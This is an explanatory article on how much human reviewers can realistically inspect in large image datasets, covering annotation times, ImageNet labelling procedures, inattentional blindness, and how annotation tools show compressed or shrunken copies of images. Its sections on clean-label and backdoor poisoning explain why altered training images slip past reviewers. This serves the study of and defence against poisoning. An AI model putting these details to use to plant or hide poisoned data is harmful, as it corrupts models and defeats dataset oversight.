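# What human reviewers of large image datasets can realistically inspect

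## What does it mean for a person to inspect an image dataset?

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually with some text attached to each, from which an AI model learns to recognise, describe or generate images. Companies and research groups build these datasets from millions or billions of pictures, and at several points in the process people look at what has gone in. This is loosely called "human review", and anyone who does it is a reviewer. Most review is meant to maintain quality, since wrong labels and broken files make models worse. Review also matters for security, because someone who manages to place altered images in a training set can change how the finished model behaves. Writers on the subject often treat the reviewer as the last safeguard against this. How reliable that safeguard is depends first on which job the reviewer is doing.

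### Annotation, curation and audit

The most familiar job is annotation. An annotator, usually paid by the piece or the hour, labels images one at a time with a category name, a caption or a box around an object. When people do this by hand, someone has seen every labeled image. ImageNet, which was used to train a generation of image classifiers, was made this way. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the version used in ImageNet's recognition contest contains 1.35 million images, which people sorted by hand into 1,000 categories.

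A curator decides what the dataset will contain by choosing which websites or older collections to draw on, which filters to run and which duplicates to drop. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) defines the curator as whoever compiles the dataset and sets up the process that selects and formats the data. When curators look at images, they mostly look at samples to see whether a rule is working. Software then applies the rule to everything else, so an image can go through the whole process without anyone seeing it. According to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), automatic curation was already typical for the datasets behind generative models. An algorithm might mark any example that contains a forbidden word as toxic, or a second model might pick out low-quality examples.

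An audit looks for problems in an existing dataset, and its findings are often estimates. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a very large public dataset drawn from the web, for personal information. They estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés, and that its automatic face-blurring had missed at least 100 million real faces. No auditor reaches figures of that size by looking at each picture. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) acknowledges that nobody can go through today's datasets exhaustively by hand, and recommends more indirect checks, such as checking whether celebrity news sites supply too large a share of a captioning dataset. Automatic audits have limits too. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), which examined how the owners of web images signal consent, covered only two of CommonPool's smaller subsets because the whole dataset required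 more storage and computing power than was available.

These jobs can overlap. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, counts annotation as a step in curation. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool's curators were also its annotators, and that they "annotated" the images by running a face-detection program that drew boxes on them. A dataset's documentation can therefore correctly describe its images as annotated even if no person has looked at them. Finding out what review a dataset has had requires asking who or what annotated it.

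### Two kinds of collection

The datasets fall into two broad kinds. The first, the web-scale corpus, contains hundreds of millions to billions of image-text pairs that software gathers from the web. CommonPool, for example, has 12.8 billion pairs. Its curators started with web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 made by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. Software extracted image addresses and alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. The curators then downloaded the images, which gave them 16.8 billion pairs. Filters removed pairs in which they detected sexual or toxic content, and a further pass removed images that also appeared in the test sets researchers would later use to score their models. CommonPool is a table of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images again. According to Hong and colleagues,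 datasets of this sort have reached sizes at which people no longer annotate every sample by hand.

Some newer projects filter much more strictly. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset cut from 2.9 billion raw image-text pairs in existing open collections to 103.8 million. Several AI models then wrote new captions for the remaining images. The final dataset is less than four per cent of the starting material, but still about 77 times the size of the ImageNet contest set.

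An instruction-tuning corpus is smaller and is used later. It teaches a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) to do what a user asks, so each sample typically pairs an image with one or more questions and their answers. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into a corpus of 24 million samples with 17 million images. Much of the work was converting old annotations into conversation. For instance, a record that a cat was to the left of a dog became a yes-or-no question with an explanatory answer. Reviewers checked the conversion plan for each source and then a random sample of the output. A corpus of this size is not unusual, as *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses one of about 22 million samples.

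CommonPool has roughly 750 times as many pictures as FineVision, which in turn has more than twelve times as many as the ImageNet set that people labelled by hand.

### What a picture is to a model

A photo that a person sees as a beach reaches a model as an array of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the array's dimensions as height × width × channels. The channels are normally red, green and blue, and in the common file formats each pixel has a whole number for each channel, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Models usually receive ImageNet pictures as squares of 224 by 224 pixels. Each picture therefore has 50,176 pixels and, with three channels per pixel, 150,528 numbers.

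A pixel-level change alters these values slightly without changing what the picture shows. Suppose someone changes one pixel of the sky above the beach from (135, 206, 235), a pale blue, to (141, 200, 240). Red rises by 6, green falls by 6 and blue rises by 5, but the pixel is still pale blue. Researchers often describe such changes by the largest shift they allow in any single value. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a default limit of 8 for one family of alterations, which is about three per cent of the full range and more than the shift in any of the sky pixel's values.

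Many modern models first cut an image into patches, for example of 16 by 16 pixels. Vo explains that the model flattens each patch into a list of numbers and turns that list into a vector, another list of numbers that represents the patch in all later processing. A colour patch of that size holds 768 numbers, and all of them contribute to the vector. Small changes to many of these numbers can therefore add up to a large change in the vector, even when no single pixel looks different. People do not read images this way, which is why some altered images are hard for them to review.

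The limit of 8 is numerical, though, and doesn't determine what people will notice. Liu and colleagues compared 24 numerical measures of image similarity and quality with people's judgements, and found a significant gap between the scores and what people could see.

### Poisoned images

Poisoning is an attack on a model at the training stage. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes several aims in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Some poisoning degrades a model's performance overall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever its input contains a particular pattern. A poisoned image is a training image that someone has added or altered to make the model trained on it misbehave in a chosen way.

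How a developer might discover an attack depends on the attacker's aim. NIST points out that general damage to a model usually shows in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor may not show there. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks as producing the misbehaviour while leaving accuracy on clean inputs intact. A developer who tests the finished model only on normal pictures can therefore miss a backdoor, which makes it more important to inspect the training data.

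A reviewer cannot see an attacker's aim, so the relevant distinction is which part of the example the attacker has changed. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks into three groups: label-only attacks alter the label, feature-only attacks alter the image, and label-feature attacks alter both. Label-only and label-feature attacks are both label-changing poisons, which leave the label no longer matching the image. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", anyone who knows what a dog looks like can in principle catch the mismatch, whether or not the pixels have been altered.

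In a feature-only poison, the label matches the picture. For example, the picture shows a dog, the label is "dog", and only the pixel values differ from those of the original photograph. The altered pixels make a model respond to something in the picture that a person does not see. Much of the literature calls this "clean-label" poisoning. NIST regards it as a realistic threat because an outsider can often supply examples without controlling the labels that someone else gives them.

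The word "clean" in "clean-label" refers only to the label, so the image may still look altered. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) put a range of attacks through the same tests and found that some described as clean-label produced images that did not look natural and correctly labelled when people inspected them. A careful reviewer may therefore be able to see a feature-only poison, but cannot catch it by checking the label against the picture, which is the main check in annotation work.

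Even malicious label changes are somewhat harder to recognize in a web-scale corpus, where captions take the place of labels. These captions are often alt-text that nobody wrote for training, and *MONET* calls such text noisy. Captions that have little to do with their images are common in these collections, so a reviewer who finds one learns very little about whether anyone meant harm.

### The disputed backstop

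Zeng and colleagues report that people in the field traditionally regard human inspection as the final defence against poisoning. They trace this view to a highly cited survey, which they summarise as arguing that a lack of human supervision makes poisoning possible and, by implication, that human inspection would prevent it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) argue similarly in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that as training sets grow, practitioners have to automate and outsource curation, and that the absence of "trustworthy human supervision" over data collection leaves organisations exposed. This claim is more modest than the view that inspection is the final defence, because supervising data collection can mean vetting suppliers and sources. It does not imply that a person who looks at a poisoned picture will recognise it.

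Official advice also relies on human reviewers. In joint guidance on AI data security, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025) suggest that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits before a snapshot long enough for reviewers to check them. The agencies acknowledge that this depends on trusted curators who can spot malicious edits, and that subtle edits may look valid to a human reviewer while still affecting a machine. They add that data taken straight from a web crawl has no trusted curators.

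Researchers who design attacks have tended to assume that their images would pass inspection. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) argues that its attacks are difficult to detect because the training images are correctly labelled and arouse no suspicion. *Phantasia* (2026) states that a numerical limit on pixel changes "ensures visual imperceptibility". Such a limit restricts how far pixel values move, but finding out what people see requires showing them the images.

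Liu and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that most attacks were intended or claimed to be hardly noticeable to the human eye, but very few papers had tested this with people. One exception is *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which asked 20 people to pick out altered images and reported that they did no better than guessing. But an attack's designers have an interest in that result, and a test of one method says little about the others. Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each tested a wide range of attacks on human reviewers, and their results do not fully support either side's assumptions.

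## How long do annotators look at each image, and what are they asked?

Annotators usually spend one or two seconds on each image when they only have to confirm a label. Drawing a box or describing the picture takes longer. Because these tasks all concern what the picture shows, annotators have little reason to look for signs of tampering, and usually no way to report any they notice.

### Time per image

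The people who planned ImageNet started by estimating the labour. Fei-Fei and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, give the calculation. They had 40,000 categories in mind, with 10,000 candidate images for each, and wanted about three people to check every image. They assumed that a person could judge two images a second, since the eye rests on one point for only about 200 milliseconds at a time. The work would then take

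40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or about 19 years for one person who never stopped. (The slide misprints the total as ten times larger, but its figure of 19 years is right.) Divided among 100 people, this comes to about ten weeks of round-the-clock work. The team first thought of using students, but eventually turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

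Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues repeated ImageNet's labelling task on Mechanical Turk for *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), and their pay rates give a rough idea of how long workers looked at each image. They paid $0.23 per grid of 48 images, a rate chosen so that most workers would earn at least $9 an hour. Most workers therefore spent at most 0.23 ÷ 9 × 3,600 = 92 seconds on a grid, or 1.9 seconds per image. Elsewhere, the paper gives the pay as $0.20 per grid and the hourly rate as about $12, which implies 60 seconds per grid, or 1.25 seconds per image.

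Both figures are averages over the whole task, including the time spent reading the category's definition, scrolling and clicking, so annotators spent less time than this looking at the pictures. The time per image probably varied from a glance to several seconds. At these speeds, the checks ImageNet's planners had in mind would have taken one person between 48 and 73 years.

Direct timing produces a similar figure. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check images for a named subject at their own pace. The workers averaged 1.7 seconds per image. They took 1.5 seconds to decide whether a picture showed a dog and 1.9 seconds to decide whether it showed people eating breakfast.

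In *Best of both worlds*, Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei measured seven kinds of annotation and found that the median worker took 5.34 seconds to say whether an image contained a given object, about three times as long as in the grid. One possible reason is that someone working through a grid keeps a single category in mind for 48 images, whereas someone answering separate questions has to start afresh each time. Drawing a box around an object took 10.21 seconds, and earlier studies the paper cites found that an accurate box took 7 to 42 seconds.

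Long descriptions take much more time. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), which presents a family of open vision-language models and their training data, Deitke, Clark and colleagues had annotators describe about 712,000 images aloud, spending 60 to 90 seconds on each. A worker on one of the $0.23 grids would have gone through more than 30 images in the first minute.

| What the annotator does | Seconds per image | Where the figure comes from |
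|---|---|---|
| Presses a key when a named object appears in a rapid stream | 0.1 | Display speed, Krishna and colleagues |
| Checks a label, as ImageNet's planners imagined it | 0.5 | Assumption, Fei-Fei and Deng |
| Ticks matching images in a grid of 48 | 1.25 to 1.9 | Calculated from pay, Engstrom and colleagues |
| Checks images for a named subject at their own pace | 1.7 | Measured average, Krishna and colleagues |
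| Answers whether one image contains an object | 5.34 | Measured median, Russakovsky and colleagues |
| Judges whether a box fits an object | 5.89 | Measured median, Russakovsky and colleagues |
| Names an object in the image | 9.46 | Measured median, Russakovsky and colleagues |
| Draws a box | 10.21 | Measured median, Russakovsky and colleagues |
| Describes the image aloud | 60 to 90 | Set by the task, Deitke and colleagues |

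### A tenth of a second per image

The fastest method in the table comes from Krishna and colleagues, who tested how little time an annotator needs. They showed people streams of 100 images at 100 milliseconds each and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. They told the annotators to expect to miss some. Nobody can react within 100 milliseconds, so a later image is already on the screen by the time someone presses the key. In a calibration test with 1,000 workers, the average delay was 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92.

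Because the delay is fairly regular, software can use it to estimate which image prompted a key press. Suppose the 20th image in a stream shows a dog. It appears 1.9 seconds after the start, and the annotator presses the key at about 2.3 seconds, when the 23rd or 24th image is showing. The software counts back by the usual delay and spreads a bell curve of probability over the images around the 20th. One key press isn't enough to identify the dog among these images, but five people see the same images in different random orders, so the dog has different neighbours each time. When the software adds up the probabilities from all five people, the dog's total stands out, and the software labels every image whose total passes a chosen threshold. The calculation also uses an image classifier's guess about each picture, so the result depends only partly on the annotators.

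Krishna and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images, with 500 examples of each of three subjects. They compared it with the usual method, in which three people work at their own pace and the majority decides. Precision, the share of chosen images that really showed the subject, was 0.97 for both. Recall, the share of the subject's images that the method found, fell from 0.96 to 0.81, while total human time per image fell from 5.1 seconds to 0.5. Recall was 0.94 for dogs but only 0.74 for people eating breakfast. The missed images may not matter to someone building a dataset of dog pictures, who can collect more, but a security check can't make up for a missed image that way.

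The method did much worse when annotators had to press the key for images *without* a dog. Recall at 100 milliseconds fell to 0.31, and the researchers had to slow the stream to 500 milliseconds to raise it to 0.90. They concluded that the method is poor at finding anomalies. They explained that a dog can catch the eye at once, whereas checking that there is no dog means scanning the whole picture. Searching for altered images is probably more like checking that there is no dog, because signs of alteration can be anywhere in the picture and have no standard appearance.

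### The labelling task step by step

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-documented version of ImageNet's labelling task. The team followed the original procedure as closely as they could to make a new test set, ImageNetV2.

They first searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category's name and synonyms, which gave them 208,145 candidate images. Each image's proposed label came from the search term, and annotators then decided whether that label was right.

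Each task showed an annotator a grid of 48 candidate images for one category, such as "English foxhound", with a short definition and a link to Wikipedia. The researchers told annotators to tick the box under each image that contained at least one object of that type, regardless of "occlusions, other objects, and clutter or text in the scene". Drawings and paintings were the only images annotators had to reject because of how they were made.

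At least six of the 48 images were gold items, which have known answers and are used to check whether annotators are paying attention. Recht and colleagues took them from the original ImageNet, three from the category in question and three from a closely related one, and placed them at random in the grid. They also disguised the web addresses and resized the new images to match the originals, so that annotators could not easily spot the gold items.

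At least ten people worked on each grid. The researchers then calculated each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who ticked it. The original ImageNet team had used similar votes and kept an image if a convincing majority approved it, with a different threshold for each category. Recht and colleagues instead chose new images so that the distribution of selection frequencies in each category matched that of the original images. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old one.

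Selection frequency depends heavily on who the annotators are and how the task is set up. When Engstrom and colleagues measured it again, the original ImageNet images scored 0.85 instead of 0.71. They had paid more and put more genuine examples in each grid, but thought the most important difference was that they accepted only workers who had had at least 95 per cent of their earlier tasks approved. They cite an experiment in which 33.9 per cent of unscreened workers failed an attention test, compared with 2.6 per cent of those who met this standard. One question asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack, and 16.4 per cent of the unscreened workers said yes.

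After the annotators had finished, Recht and colleagues reviewed all 10,000 images of the new test set themselves. Their screen showed ten candidates for a category next to ten original ImageNet images. They removed pictures that were blurry, unrepresentative or "overly edited", drew replacements, and repeated the process until the set stopped changing after 33 rounds. Unlike the annotators, they could reject a photograph for being visibly altered, but they were trying to keep the set typical of ImageNet and were not looking for subtle tampering. This kind of review is hard to extend to larger collections such as ImageNet's contest set, which is more than 100 times the size of the one they checked.

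### No answer for an altered image

The foxhound grid gives annotators no way to report that an image looks altered. An annotator who notices a strange texture across one of the dogs can only tick the box, which confirms that the picture shows an English foxhound, or leave it blank, which counts as a vote that it doesn't. The box-drawing and naming tasks that Russakovsky and colleagues timed have no option for reporting alterations either.

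An unticked box is also unlikely to make anyone suspicious. With ten annotators, one dissenting vote lowers the selection frequency from 1.0 to 0.9, and differences of that size are common. If 70 per cent of all annotators would tick an image and ten of them see it, there is about a 15 per cent chance that nine or more will tick it, and about the same chance that five or fewer will. A researcher who looks at the totals cannot tell whether an annotator left the box unticked out of suspicion, by mistake, or because they disagreed about the dog's breed.

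Gold items test only whether annotators recognise the object, so they don't help with this. Engstrom and colleagues flagged a grid as poor work if the annotator selected fewer than six images or more than one of the six images from other categories. They discarded all the work of anyone whose grids failed too often. Someone could overlook every altered image in a dataset and still pass these checks. In the version by Recht and colleagues, an annotator who didn't select an odd-looking foxhound might even lose marks if it was a gold item.

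Pay also discourages annotators from looking longer. Engstrom and colleagues paid $0.23 per grid, or about half a cent per image. An annotator who spent four seconds on each image would take 192 seconds per grid and earn about $4.30 an hour instead of $9. Recht and colleagues had paid $0.10 per grid, or about a fifth of a cent per image, which comes to less than $4 an hour at 92 seconds per grid.

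Annotators also risked not being paid at all. In their instructions, Engstrom and colleagues warned that blatantly incorrect answers might lead to rejection. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full-time and later helped to organise its workers, describes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. Krishna and colleagues argue that harsh penalties made people check even simple items slowly and carefully. But annotators would have taken that care to give the answer the customer expected, and these customers were asking about objects.

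Giving annotators more time doesn't change what they are asked. Those who described pictures for Deitke and colleagues had at least 30 times as long per image as those on the $0.23 grids, and might well have noticed a visible flaw. But their guidelines covered such things as the objects in the picture, where they were, any text and the background, so any flaw they mentioned would have been one more detail in a long description.

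### Wrong labels that annotators let through

Annotators miss a good deal even when asked what a picture shows. When Russakovsky and colleagues asked about an object that was not in the image, annotators correctly said no 98 per cent of the time. But that test used 200 fairly distinct kinds of object, while ImageNet's contest has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, including 24 breeds of terrier.

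In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined how the design of the labeling task affects annotators' answers. ImageNet's annotators saw one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other categories were. Someone shown a small, wiry dog and the label "Norfolk terrier" may well tick the box without knowing that "Norwich terrier" is also a category. The researchers call this a somewhat leading question because it makes people prone to say yes.

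To measure the effect, they took 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, the labelled images that researchers use to test their models. For each image, they collected about 14 possible labels: the ImageNet label and the top predictions of ten image classifiers. They then ran the usual grid task separately for each label, with nine annotators per grid. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, annotators ticked another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. For more than 70 per cent, they did so at least half as often.

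Some of these extra labels were correct, because more than a fifth of the images contained objects from several categories. But annotators also approved many labels, sometimes as many as ten, for images in which they saw only one object. They chose far fewer when Tsipras and colleagues showed them the most likely labels side by side and asked which one fitted the main object. This task was slower and more expensive, at $0.08 per image compared with $0.20 for a grid of 48. Even then, their choice matched ImageNet's label for only about 80 per cent of the images.

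Not all of these disagreements are errors, since a photograph of a man in a suit and tie can reasonably have either label. For a stricter count, Tsipras and colleagues looked for images whose official label no annotator had ticked. They found 150 in 10,000, or 1.5 per cent, and thought these were probably mistakes in the original dataset.

For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to pick out doubtful-looking labels and asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare each one with the algorithm's suggestion. They estimated that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and that the average over ten widely used test sets is at least 3.3 per cent. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the algorithm had passed over. The ImageNet estimate is higher than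 the earlier 1.5 per cent partly because Tsipras and colleagues counted an image as an error only if every annotator had rejected its label.

Experience and motivation reduce such mistakes but don't remove them. Fei-Fei and Deng cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who practised the ImageNet task and then tested himself on it. He was allowed five guesses per image, and for 5.1 per cent of images none of them matched the official label. Two of the main reasons were that he had trouble telling similar categories apart and didn't realise that some categories existed.

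A reviewer's approval is weaker evidence against a label-changing poison than it seems, because annotators reliably notice plainly wrong labels but are much less reliable at noticing wrong labels that are plausible. ImageNet contained many such errors, all of them accidental. A feature-only poison would pass even a perfect label check because it leaves the label correct.

### What people see at a glance

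One or two seconds is plenty of time to recognise what a photograph shows. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond if they saw an animal. They were right about 94 per cent of the time. Their brain activity differed between pictures with and without animals within about 150 milliseconds of the picture appearing.

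In *Detecting Meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per Picture* (2014), Potter, Wyble and colleagues showed people rapid sequences of 6 or 12 pictures and asked whether a particular one, such as a smiling couple, had been among them. People did better than chance at 13 milliseconds per picture, even when they learned what to look for only after the sequence ended. They did better with longer exposures and when they knew the target in advance.

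These experiments help explain why fast annotation works so well for ordinary labels. But they measured how quickly people grasp the subject of a picture, which people can do without noticing everything else in view. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to see something in plain sight while concentrating on something else.

In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the scene for about five seconds. Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46 per cent did not notice.

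Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

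Neither experiment involved dataset annotators, and a gorilla in a video or a lung scan is different from a flaw in a holiday photograph, so the rates don't apply directly to annotation. But the gorillas were large and easy to see for anyone looking for them, while many pixel-level changes are small and hard to see even for someone looking for them. An annotator who is looking for foxhounds and has been told to ignore clutter and text is in a worse position to notice such a change than the radiologists were to notice the gorilla. If annotators approve altered images during ordinary labelling, that doesn't prove the changes are invisible, because the annotators may have been attending to something else.

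### After Mechanical Turk

Much of this evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026 after nearly 21 years. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the only reason Amazon gave was that it had carried out an assessment. It had stopped accepting new customers the month before the announcement. Amazon's documentation still listed more than 500,000 workers, but the company did not disclose how many were active at the end. Kauffman writes that workers had about a month's notice, and that most of those she encountered heard the news from one another.

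No single marketplace has taken over Mechanical Turk's image work. The Next Web reports that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to help train models, and that the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents. Scale AI is the closest to image annotation, since it began by labelling camera and sensor data for self-driving cars. Mercor mainly recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI models, while Prolific began by finding participants for academic studies. Better pay and screening may lead to more careful work, but these firms publish little about how long their annotators spend on each image, so the Mechanical Turk figures are still the most useful guide to simple labelling.

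AI models now do some of the work that once required people to look at the pictures, such as writing the captions in the MONET dataset. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland who found that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers were themselves using AI models to complete their tasks. Those workers were summarising medical abstracts, so the figure may not apply to images, but current models can label and describe pictures too. If an annotator submits a model's answer, the records will show that the image was reviewed by a person, who may never have looked at it closely.

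## Do reviewers see the same pixels that the model is trained on?

Often they don't. Several annotation and curation tools can show reviewers a smaller or more heavily compressed copy of each image, which loads faster, while keeping the original file for training. A slight alteration to the original may be faint or missing in the copy. How much this matters depends on the alteration, the tool's settings and how the training software processes the images.

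### From the stored file to the eye

Suppose a dataset's server holds a 640-by-480-pixel photograph, probably as a PNG, which preserves every pixel value exactly, or a JPEG, which discards some detail to save space. When a reviewer opens the photograph in a web-based tool, the server may send a more compressed copy. For a whole page of images, it may send thumbnails, which are small copies made in advance. The browser then enlarges or shrinks whatever it receives to fit the space on the page. Finally, the monitor turns the pixel values into light, which the reviewer sees from perhaps 60 centimetres away.

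Each of these steps can remove detail that later steps cannot restore. Zooming in on a compressed copy enlarges the image but does not recover detail lost in compression.

The training software usually reads the stored file and shrinks the image to the model's input size, so the reviewer and the model receive different versions of the same photograph.

In some web-scale corpora, the reviewer and the model may not even start from the same file. CommonPool users download each picture from its web address, and the website may have resized, recompressed or replaced the picture since a curator looked at it.

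### Which copy each tool shows

CVAT, a popular open-source program for annotating images, uses separate copies of each image. According to *Workspace*, a part of CVAT's manual, the program uses original-quality images for exporting datasets and automatic annotation. Human annotators see compressed images, which reduces traffic between the server and their computers. Whoever creates a task can set the quality of these images from 5 (highly compressed) to 100 (not compressed).

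Automatic annotation makes this difference more of a problem because a model can propose labels from the original image, and an annotator may then check them against the compressed one. If an alteration in the original has misled the model, the annotator might see a wrong label but not the pixels that caused it.

CVAT's manual doesn't give a default image quality. CVAT's *DataRequest class reference* lists the setting as required for image tasks, so a person or a program has to choose a number. A guide to CVAT's command-line tool on the documentation service Mintlify lists a default of 70. An example in CVAT's *Command line interface (CLI)* uses 75, which is also the default in Voxel51's *CVAT Integration*, a guide to sending images to CVAT from FiftyOne, a program for browsing and curating datasets. If nobody changed the setting, 70 to 75 is a reasonable guess for the quality annotators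 saw, but knowing that they used CVAT isn't enough to be sure.

FiftyOne displays full image files by default. This can be slow with large images, so Voxel51's *FiftyOne Tips and Tricks for Accelerating Computer Vision Workflows* (2023) suggests creating low-resolution thumbnails for the browsing grid. Clicking on a thumbnail opens the high-resolution file. The example in Voxel51's *Using the FiftyOne App* creates thumbnails with one side of 32 pixels. A curator who scrolls through thousands of these and opens a few dozen has seen the full files of only those few dozen.

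These thumbnails are separate files, and FiftyOne finds them through a path stored with each image. If someone replaces an original after the thumbnails are made, the grid can keep showing the old picture. FiftyOne can also show each labelled object as a separate crop. The reviewer then doesn't see the rest of the photograph unless they zoom out or change a setting.

Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, lets visitors browse them online. Its manual page *Download slices of rows* explains that the viewer serves images from temporary cached copies and gives the width and height of each. The page's example is a 32 × 32 picture from CIFAR-100, a well-known collection of tiny images, and the cached copy is a JPEG. CIFAR-100's creators distributed the images as raw pixel values, so the picture must have been compressed later. The page doesn't explain when or at what quality, and other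 datasets may be handled differently. For some datasets over 5 gigabytes, the viewer shows only the first 100 rows.

A customer of the annotation company Labelbox reported the same problem in *Low resolution issue*, a thread on the company's forum. They said an 800 by 1600 pixel image looked much worse than the original when they zoomed in, which made annotation harder, and they couldn't find a setting to turn this off. The reply asked them to open a support ticket for an engineer to investigate, so the thread doesn't establish the cause or how Labelbox normally treats images.

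Document-scanning software can show people an image that differs even more from the one it processes. ABBYY's *Creating a project* describes software that stores each scanned page as an original, low-quality copies in colour and in black and white, and a thumbnail. The software reads text from the original, while its operators may see the smaller black-and-white copy. Its designers made the same trade-off as CVAT's, although it isn't a tool for building training sets.

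| Tool | What a person sees | What the software reads or exports |
|---|---|---|
| CVAT | A compressed copy, at a quality chosen for the task | The original |
| FiftyOne, default settings | The full file | The full file |
| FiftyOne with thumbnails | A small copy in the grid, and the full file after a click | The full file |
| Hugging Face viewer | A temporary cached copy | The dataset's own files, which users download separately |
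| ABBYY's scanning software | A copy at a chosen display quality, which may be black and white | The original |

These designs are reasonable for labelling, which requires much less image detail than looking for pixel-level changes. An annotator can easily recognise a foxhound at quality 70, and CVAT's manual recommends changing the compression only when small objects are hard to see.

### What shrinking does to a small change

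The simplest way to shrink an image is to replace each block of pixels with its average. If the image is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, each 4 × 4 block becomes one pixel.

Suppose someone has altered the photograph by making each pixel 8 levels brighter or darker at random. In a given block, nine of the 16 pixels might have become brighter and seven darker. The average change is then

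(9 × 8 − 7 × 8) ÷ 16 = 1 level.

The averages of other blocks will rise or fall somewhat, but the pixel changes mostly cancel, so the typical change in a block's average is 8 ÷ √16 = 2 levels. About 79 per cent of blocks change by 2 levels or less. Only about one in 33,000 changes by the full 8 levels, because that requires all 16 pixels to move in the same direction.

By contrast, shrinking the picture does not weaken a smooth change. If all 16 pixels become 8 levels brighter, their average also becomes 8 levels brighter. Thumbnails therefore remove fine grain but preserve broad shifts in brightness or colour.

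In general, shrinking an image by a factor of *n* in each direction divides a random change by about *n*. For example, if a tool fitted ImageNet's grid of 48 images onto a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen in eight columns and six rows, each image would get at most 240 × 180 pixels. The 640 × 480 photograph would have to shrink by a factor of about 2.7, which would divide a random change by about the same factor.

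| How the photograph is shown | Shrinking factor | Typical size of a random change of ±8 | Size of a smooth change of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 640 × 480 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| One of 48 on a screen, 240 × 180 | 2.7 | 3 | 8 |
| Quarter size, 160 × 120 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Thumbnail, 43 × 32 | 15 | 0.5 | 8 |

In the smallest thumbnail, the random change is typically about half a level. Pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding will often remove it. Resizing software may weight neighbouring pixels differently, which would change these figures somewhat.

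Even if a smooth change survives, the reviewer may not notice it. A sky that is 8 levels brighter throughout still looks like an ordinary sky to someone who has never seen the original.

### What JPEG compression does to a small change

Compression can weaken an alteration without reducing the image's dimensions. According to a textbook chapter from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, formats such as JPEG save space partly by dropping detail that the eye cannot resolve, which "changes the numbers but not the experience". This is harmless for a holiday photograph, but a model works from the numbers, so the change may affect it.

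A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. According to Adobe's *qlt*, the documentation for its image server's quality setting, typical encoders then reduce the resolution of the colour values. This averages fine changes in colour but not brightness before the main compression begins.

The encoder next divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns. The coarsest pattern is an even grey, and the finest resembles a small checkerboard. A number called a frequency coefficient gives the amount of each pattern in the block. Up to this point, the image has lost almost nothing, because the 64 coefficients are enough to rebuild the block's 64 brightness values.

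The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When a browser opens the file, it multiplies the number by the step size again:

restored coefficient = step size × round(original coefficient ÷ step size).

A coefficient of 64 becomes 60 with a step size of 10. A coefficient of 8 becomes zero with a step size of 59, so the pattern it represents disappears from the block.

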